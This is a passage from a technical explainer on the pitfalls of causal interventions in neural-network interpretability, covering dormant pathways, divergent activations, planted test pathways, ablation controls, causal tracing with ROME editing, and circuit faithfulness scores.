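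The argument that experiments can refute a bad alignment is only a partial reply, because it holds only for a fixed alignment or a search over a limited class of maps. An unlimited search succeeds whatever the network does, so experiments cannot refute its result.

Another reply uses Sutter and colleagues' own finding that the Pythia models needed simpler and simpler maps to reach a perfect score on the indirect-object task as training progressed. The simplest map that works therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned, even though the existence of a working map does not. This suggests reporting accuracy for a series of maps of increasing complexity, and running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. An alignment that works equally well on the random copy is no evidence about what the trained network computes, so the copy serves the same purpose as the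 control task in Geiger and colleagues' work on BERT.

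## Interventions that put the network in states it never reaches

A swap can succeed by switching on a part of the network that no ordinary input ever uses. Two units are enough to show how this happens. Both copy the input, so h1 = h2 = x, and the output is

y = min(h1, h2) + max(0, h1 − h2)

On every input the units are equal, so the second term is 0 and the first supplies the whole output. An intervention on h1 can make them differ:

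| x | Intervention | h1 | h2 | min(h1, h2) | max(0, h1 − h2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | h1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | h1 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting h1 to 1 on x = 0 gives an output of 1, as expected if h1 carried x to the output. But the first term is still 0, and the output comes entirely from a term that is never active on real inputs. The swap in the other direction also gives the expected output, through the first term, so interchange accuracy for h1 is 100%. Here an impossible combination of activations makes an intervention succeed, whereas spoofing can make a component look too important by adding damage.

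That success is misleading if we take it to mean that the network normally gets its answer from h1 alone. On ordinary inputs, only the first term contributes to the output, and it needs both units to be on. If we deleted the second term, the network would behave exactly as before on every input, but setting h1 to 1 on x = 0 would no longer change the output. In the full network, though, h1 does control the output, because the two terms add up to h1 whatever values the units take.

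### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the same thing can happen when researchers patch a direction in activation space. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let a · v measure how far an activation a extends along it. Patching along v changes the base activation to

patched = base + (source · v − base · v) · v

The patch can change the answer only if the two inputs differ along v and movement along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from unrelated directions. A disconnected direction carries information about the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. A dormant direction could change the output, but the activation along it is the same on every input. If v is a mixture of the two, patching along v turns the inputs' difference along the disconnected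 direction into a change along the dormant one.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden units are H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, and its output is 2 · H2 + H3. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and v is (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5).
2. The source extends 4/√2 further along v than the base does.
3. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1).
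4. The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

This is the network's usual output for the input 5. But H3, the only unit that normally carries the number to the output, still has its old value of 1. The change came through H2, which is 0 on every real input.

MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap, on an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit, and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. They expect such directions in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream.

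Makelov and colleagues found another case in factual recall, which may explain why researchers could change a fact by editing weights in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway.

They do not reject directional patching altogether. They found a direction for name position in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments on the heads that use it, instead of relying only on the change in the final answer.

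### Is it an illusion?

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider these cases to be discoveries about how networks represent information.

Part of their reply concerns the test that Makelov and colleagues used. The test splits a direction into a part that the next weights cancel and a part that they pass on, then patches along only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. In the toy network, H3 is clearly the right answer. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which they pass on. Patching along the second part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the test rejects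 the correct direction.

The 20% depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues do this, although they note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. In this network, patching along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, so rescaling reduces the problem, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the problem worse. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it accepts both. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. Neither version can tell the two apart here, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test but not their reasoning about the rescaling. A real MLP block has hundreds of outputs instead of one, and the rescaled test may tell directions apart better there.

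Their broader argument is that inputs move a layer's activations along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect these to avoid the directions that the next weights cancel. In the toy network, every real activation lies along (1, 0, 1), and the H1 part of that has no effect. A direction that follows the data will usually include some disconnected activity. On this view, overlap with cancelled directions is normal and isn't evidence against an explanation.

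Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, but interchange accuracy for the MLP directions was between 0% and 4.2%, compared with around 85% in their own study of a larger model. They interpret the low accuracy as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logit difference fell instead of interchange accuracy. The difference can fall a long way without the other name's logit becoming the larger one.

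That is a good reason to doubt that these directions would have fooled someone who checked accuracy, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the toy example, where the patch succeeds every time. The two sides largely disagree about what a successful patch should establish. A dormant pathway is a real finding about what *can* control the output, but to explain how the network produces its answers on ordinary inputs, we also need evidence that the pathway is active on them.

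### How often activations leave their natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce divergent representations, which are activations that the network would not produce itself. Swapping single coordinates between activations nearly always produces them, given enough swaps. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that the same happens with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

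They then measured the divergence caused by three common methods:

- adding the difference between the average activations of two classes;
- replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions;
- swapping directions found by a version of distributed alignment search for large language models.

Grant and colleagues measured how far intervened activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the baseline from comparing natural activations with each other. They stress that this does not by itself make the conclusions drawn with these methods wrong.

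Some divergence from the network's natural states does not affect later computation. If the next weights W map a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the rest of the network computes what it would have computed without the change. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value, because replacing a 7 with a 3 then leaves the output the same, even though it may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Such divergence could still mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside W, so whether it is harmful again depends on the claim being made.

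Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, and they give an example in which adding a class difference does so. The activations have four numbers, (a1, a2, a3, a4), and the network chooses class A if any of three later units is active. Two of those units matter here:

first = max(0, 0.75·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 0.5·a4 − 0.5)
third = max(0, a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is active in all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

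Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which leaves the first unit at 0 and raises the third to 0.5. Adding it to the second gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which raises the first unit to 0.25 and leaves the third at 0. Both answers change to class A as intended, but one does so through a unit that real class A inputs never activate, which a success rate of 100% would not reveal.

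A hidden pathway may also cause problems only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a signal from elsewhere in the network that can favour a third class, C. After the intervention, a signal of 0.8 changes the answer to C, whereas the signal would otherwise have to be at least 1. Because nobody can test every context, a researcher might try only weak signals and conclude that the intervention is safe.

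To reduce divergence, they add a penalty to the training of the alignment. For each swap, they average the natural activations on inputs that already have the intended combination of values. If c is that average and ĥ is the patched activation, the penalty is

½ · ‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, c)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the two-unit network, the average for inputs with x = 1 is (1, 1). Swapping only h1 on x = 0 gives (1, 0), which the penalty disfavours. Swapping both units gives exactly (1, 1), so the penalty favours the alignment that matches how the network normally works.

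In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small amounts of this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version applied only to the directions that mattered reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with almost perfect accuracy. Alignments trained with this version worked better on classes left out of training.

The penalty reduces all divergence, whether harmful or not, and even a small divergence could activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

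### Planting hidden pathways

Such a method is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

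Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · z − b)

where z is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than u · z on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u · z above b, the unit becomes active and can affect the answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four kinds of pathway:

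| Pathway | How it reaches the output | Unnatural activity in single units? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units push the answer directly | Yes |
| Hijack | The planted units drive one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | They drive 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | They drive 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | No, only in the combination |

Liu and Chen can switch off the planted units, so they know exactly which successes depend on those units. They count a success as having the wrong mechanism if the answer flips when the pathways are off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including ordinary patches, class differences multiplied by up to 5, and several kinds of learned direction.

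### Distance at the patched site

An obvious test for a wrong-mechanism success is whether the patched activation looks unusual. Liu and Chen scored this and other measures by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1 and two genuine ones score 2 and 0, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect measure gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A measure below 0.5 tends to score genuine successes higher.

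The distance to the nearest natural activation never had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task. On the gender task, the AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the pathway, so the successes that relied on planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

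A more basic problem is that no measure of distance from the natural states can show whether an intervention uses the hidden term, because that depends on what the network does afterwards. In the two-unit network, setting h1 to 1 on x = 0 gives the state (1, 0), and setting it to 0 on x = 1 gives (0, 1). Both are at a distance of 1 from each natural state, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but only (1, 0) uses the hidden term.

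Some software relies on such distances all the same. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When a user patches an activation a, the library computes its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations with mean μ and covariance Σ:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

For a single number, D is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The library flags patches with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference between the two responses' scores, and pernicious otherwise.

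The threshold of 2 looks far too low. Over the activations used to estimate μ and Σ, the average of D² equals the number of dimensions. One of the models that Nadaf studies has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation would have a D of about 64. Unless the library rescales the distance, it will flag almost everything. The label then depends only on the size of the effect, and we would also expect a large effect from patching a component that matters. Nadaf describes the check as only a partial mitigation.

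In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. The distance was fairly useful in GPT-2 but mostly did worse than chance in Qwen, so a researcher would not know in advance whether it would work in a new model.

### Clamping what comes afterwards

Liu and Chen's alternative is to check whether the answer depends on unusual activity later in the network. Their test has four steps:

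1. Run the model on many ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Perform the intervention and note the answer and its logit difference.
3. Run it again, forcing each later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution. It is 0 if clamping removes no support for the answer, and 1 if clamping removes as much support as the model normally has for an answer.

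In the two-unit network, we can treat the two terms of the output as the later neurons. Setting h1 = 1 on x = 0 gives an output of 1, with the first term at 0 and the second at 1. On real inputs with that output, the first term is always 1 and the second is always 0. If we only cap each term at its value on those real inputs, as we would for a neuron that is too active, the second term drops to 0 and the output is no longer 1. A strict clamp would also raise the first term to 1, which restores the output. Clamping can therefore hide the problem by supplying the activity that the natural mechanism is missing. Liu and Chen raise a similar concern about real models, where later layers may compensate for the clamp.

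Here are the results for successful interventions. Each range covers all four models and both tasks:

| Measure | AUROC, first three pathways | AUROC, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when a pathway pushes individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is partly by design. Clamping a silent planted unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success.

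In-range pathways are a harder test because every neuron stays within its usual limits. The same is true of the state (1, 0), where 1 and 0 are both ordinary values for a unit and only the combination is new. To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen first moved the later activations towards patterns found among their 30 nearest natural neighbours, then clamped them. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but left it at 0.48 on Qwen's gender task, where no measure they tried was reliably better than chance.

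Individual results also vary more than the averages suggest. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report only averages over many experiments.

### Searches find the shortcut

Liu and Chen also used planted pathways to test Makelov and colleagues' concern about learned directions, by training distributed alignment search on models that contained the pathways. On the gender task, with the three kinds of pathway visible in single neurons, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes got most of their support from the planted units. The search only has to produce the right answer, so it used the planted pathway when that was easier. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and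 76% in Qwen.

To keep the search from using the model's own signal, they then excluded the 32 main directions of variation and the direction found in the unmodified model. The search should have failed, but on GPT-2's gender task it still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases with the visible pathways, and every success depended mainly on the planted pathways.

In the unrestricted search on the same task, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the natural signal was excluded, however, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways, even with the penalty. Liu and Chen have tried this penalty only on GPT-2.

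These results show that a search will use a shortcut that someone has built, but not how often real networks contain one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patches, class differences and unrestricted learned directions had a hidden-pathway contribution above 1, and in Qwen none did. Even when searches in Pythia-6.9B excluded a single main direction, none of their 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation well, since the genuine signal may extend over many directions.

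The exception was the restricted search in Qwen, where about 30% of successes on the verb task exceeded 1 when the search excluded one or four main directions. Liu and Chen call these "candidate" wrong-mechanism successes because Qwen has no planted pathways to confirm them against.

The low rates are reassuring about only one form of the problem in ordinary patching. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that stayed in range. The test also leaves out attention heads and every position except the last. All the interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions than inside MLP blocks. No one has yet run a comparable test of their prediction about MLP blocks.

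### A disturbance of the same size

Unnatural states can also exaggerate the damage from an ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a size-matched control to measure how much of that damage would result from any disturbance of the same size at the same point.

Replacing a block's output by its mean adds the disturbance Δ = mean − output to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, 0, −4), for instance, the control might add (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, but the shuffled version no longer matches what the block computed. The difference in damage is the content effect:

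C = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

If C is positive, losing the block's particular output hurts more than a disturbance of that size would anyway.

The study applied this to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another kind of block called Mamba. In the smallest model, ablating a block labelled L2B4 reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other single block. Shuffled disturbances at the same place reduced it by 1.29 points on average, so C was −0.16. The damage from removing L2B4 is therefore little evidence of what the block computes, although it would normally make L2B4 count as the most important block. Averaged over all 12 blocks, C was very close to zero.

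The same control did show content effects in two other image classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. In DeiT-Small, a real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than its shuffled version. Part of the contrast arises because removing any one MambaVision block does only 0.34 points of damage on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Relative to total damage, the content effects in the smallest MambaVision model were about as large as those in Swin-T.

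As a group, however, the blocks do matter for what they compute. Ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision model lowered performance by 20.58 points. Shuffled disturbances lowered it by only 7.81, even when the study used the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that their disturbances would still reinforce each other.

Resample ablation cannot replace this control. The difference between two independent activations has twice the variance of one activation's difference from the mean, so resampling changes the activation about √2 times as much as mean ablation does. If resampling does more damage, the larger change may be the only reason.

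Shuffling can move a large value into a channel that is normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. The study therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels, which preserves each channel's magnitude. The study also needed several shuffles per block because results varied between shuffles. For one Swin-T block, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

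A size-matched control cannot detect hidden pathways. Setting h1 to 1 on x = 0 adds (1, 0) to the units of the two-unit network. The shuffled control adds (0, 1), which leaves the output at 0. Only the real patch changes the output, so it passes the test, even though its entire effect comes from a term that is otherwise never active.

### Checks for a careful study

A study that claims an intervention succeeds through the network's normal mechanism needs different checks from one that claims an ablation does damage because of what the ablated component computes.

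For a claim about the normal mechanism:

1. Report how often the answer changes as predicted, along with the average change in logits. Compare the success rate with the model's accuracy on the task.
2. Measure how far the patched activations lie from natural ones, and compare this with the spread among natural activations. Treat a large distance as a reason to investigate, and don't treat a small one as clearance.
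3. Record the normal ranges of later units on prompts that the study does not intervene on. Liu and Chen used the same prompts for both purposes, which they consider less strict.
4. Clamp the later units to those ranges, check how many successes disappear, and repeat with a method that can detect unusual combinations.
5. If a search found the direction, run the search again with that direction excluded. Investigate any successes that remain, since they may come from a hidden pathway or from a signal spread over many directions.
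6. Plant a pathway in a copy of the model and run the same checks on it. If they miss the planted pathway, a clean result on the original model means little.
7. Repeat the intervention in varied contexts, in case it changes the answer only in some of them.

To support a claim about damage, researchers should compare each ablation with several shuffled disturbances and several with flipped signs, all on the same inputs. A statistically non-significant difference does not show that the real and shuffled damage are equal, so researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference to treat as negligible. The MambaVision study used a threshold of 0.10 percentage points, set after a pilot run and before the main experiments. It then repeated the comparison on groups of blocks, using one shared shuffle within each stage of the network.

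## What a measured effect allows one to claim

Even an intervention that passes all those checks can be overinterpreted. A paper that calls a head "responsible for" a behaviour could mean that the behaviour fails without the head, that the head can produce the behaviour, that the behaviour is located in the head, or that the head computes some particular thing. Different interventions test these claims:

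| Claim | How to test it | Result in the three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Ablate or noise the component | Zeroing h3 breaks the output on x = 1, but zeroing h1 or h2 alone does not |
| Sufficient | Denoise the component, or keep it and ablate the rest | Denoising h1 restores the output, but denoising h3 does not |
| Located there | Repeat the test on other components and other tasks | h1 and h2 score the same, so neither is *the* location |
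| Computes a stated function | Predict the results of swaps, then make them | "Copies x" predicts every swap of h1 and h2 together, but only 75% of swaps of h1 alone |

So h3 is necessary without being sufficient, and h1 is sufficient without being necessary.

Whether either word applies also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Denoising h1 works because h3 is 1 in both runs. If we keep h1 and set the other two units to zero, the output is always 0. If we set them to their means instead, the output is 1 on x = 1 and 0.5 on x = 0. A claim that h1 is sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the other units.

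A component can also be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour while its function remains unclear. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or only because the request mentions a demographic group. Removing the mediating component would stop the refusal in either case. Distinguishing the two explanations requires inputs on which they differ, such as a harmless question about a demographic group.

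### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the usual reasoning in interpretability to the philosopher David Lewis. Under Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened with C but not without it.

The definition has trouble with redundant causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the shattering depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and h1 and h2 are an example of it when x = 1.

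If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, the case is one of preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption because the backup has little effect until the component it stands in for is removed. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and look for new ones that start to matter, whereas with overdetermination they don't know which components to ablate first.

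Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not, and counting the component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This extends the advice to use both noising and denoising so that it covers cases without a matched pair of prompts. Under this criterion, h1 would count as a cause, because do(h1 = 1) on x = 0 changes the output. The criterion also increases the risk of false positives, since an injected activation may work through a dormant pathway.

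It is uncertain how many causes researchers miss this way. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also acknowledges that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each remains detectable. But some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others. Single ablations would then miss the causes of those behaviours in particular, which is worse than missing a few components at random.

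Another difficulty is that causal dependence does not always carry along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, yet the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. As a small network, let a be 1 if there is a boulder, let d = a be the ducking, and let survival be

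s = 1 − a · (1 − d)

Changing a from 1 to 0 leaves s at 1, because d changes too. Setting d to 0 while a stays at 1 changes s to 0.

This matters for circuits because many methods keep only components that affect the final output. Mueller examined a published circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit contained no earlier components leading to it. Measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output revealed earlier features, first for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original circuit showed what produces the answer but not how the model recognises the sequence.

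Including every such local cause would make the circuit too large to understand. Mueller would include at least some of them when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, but considers them less important for someone who only wants to prune or edit it.

### When every patch works and no ablation does

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree about every component at once, even without interaction or self-repair. In the idealised model, each component i adds a number cᵢ(x) to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let A be the input that supplies the activation and B the input that receives it. Then

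patching i changes the score on B by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)
ablating i changes the score on B by −cᵢ(B)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on how much it contributes to B, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

For example, suppose two components each contribute 1 on A and −1/2 on B, so the score is 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component's value from A into B gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which flips the answer, while ablating either one on B gives 0 − 1/2 = −1/2, which does not. Khemais's construction also works for any larger number of components, with a constant added to keep the score on B at −1.

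Redundancy, to which Khemais attributes the disagreement, is only part of the explanation. The same thing happens on B with a single component and a constant of −1/2. The score is again −1, and patching raises it to 1/2 while ablation raises it only to −1/2, because patching makes a change three times as large. Redundancy matters for A, where ablating one of the two components leaves the score at 1, while ablating a lone component would lower it from 1/2 to −1/2.

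Khemais also trained small transformers to look up a value by its key. A marker indicated whether the query displayed the key itself or a substitute that the network had to convert first. In one network, patching the first MLP block between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of test pairs. Ablating the weights feeding that block left accuracy on the affected format at 57%, and almost all the errors came from treating the substitute as the real key. The block was thus necessary for only some inputs, so calling it "necessary" without qualification is too coarse.

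Another of these networks shows the risk of inferring a component's function from the errors its removal causes. With one attention head removed, the network converted keys that needed no conversion, an error it made on 93% of the inputs used to test for it. With both that head and the MLP block in the same layer removed, it made the opposite error, failing to convert keys that needed conversion, on 97.7% of the relevant inputs. A researcher who stopped after the first ablation might have concluded that the head's function was to prevent conversion.

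### Tracing a fact

The difference between these claims has practical consequences when researchers try to change what a model knows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

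1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the model is likely to lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer. Measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Step 3 is denoising, so it tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring back some of the answer.

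Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations just before the answer had a large effect, as expected. More surprisingly, so did restoring middle-layer activations at an earlier position, the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the activation there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

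Meng and colleagues then restored activations at the same token while holding the MLP blocks there at their noisy values. The lowest layers lost their effect, but higher layers kept most of theirs, which suggests that the early activations act through the MLP blocks in between. Holding attention at its noisy values instead did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence that the MLP blocks play a role than the first result alone, because it tests whether the effect depends on them.

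"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

To test the hypothesis, they changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a lookup table. The activations of the block's units form a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find the key k* for "Space Needle", search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace W with

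Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives the old value Wk* plus v* − Wk*, which equals v*. The matrix C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse means the update changes other stored values only slightly. If C were the identity matrix, any key at right angles to k* would keep its old value.

In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time, so getting the new answer is weak evidence that the edit was made where the model stored the old one. Meng and colleagues put more weight on whether an edit also works for rephrased prompts and leaves answers about other subjects unchanged.

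### Editing somewhere else

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, then edits should work best at the layers where the trace for that fact is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit as

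rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For the same fact and layer, they computed the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered when it restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

The correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. A statistical model using only the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing effects were strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods had been using, yet edits within that range still changed those facts.

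In the main experiment, rewrite scores were close to the ceiling, averaging 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and measures, including performance on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and repeated the study on GPT-2 XL and a second set of facts. Tracing still barely helped predict editing success, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

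They also changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. Across five tasks, including erasing the old fact and strengthening it, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the situation in a trace. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the trace.

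One interpretation, from Hase and colleagues, is that tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows which weights can change the answer. The three-unit network also shows this difference. Denoising h1 or h2 has an effect of 1, and denoising h3 has an effect of 0. Suppose we want to edit the network so that it outputs 0 on x = 1. Fixing h1 at 0 fails, because h2 still turns the output on. Fixing h3 at 0 works, although h3 carries no information about x.

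They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Because the residual stream accumulates information, an edit at one layer might override what other layers have written. They acknowledge a difficulty with this idea, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer.

The noise may also be part of the explanation. Zhang and Nanda found that it damaged the attention patterns in the indirect-object circuit, so some traces may measure recovery from that damage. Noise cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting representations to zero instead.

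The result undermines a common way of confirming a location, which is to edit the model there and see whether its behaviour changes. The same edit might have worked in many other places, so a study has to try those too before it can support a claim about location. The result does not refute the claim that middle MLP blocks help to recall facts. Hase and colleagues still consider traces informative about which representations contain a fact, and they note that ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, as tracing suggested.

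### How the test changes the circuit's score

Claims about whole circuits usually rest on a faithfulness score, which compares the model's performance when everything outside the circuit is ablated with the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that repeating this test with small changes in method gave very different scores, some above 100% and others below 0%.

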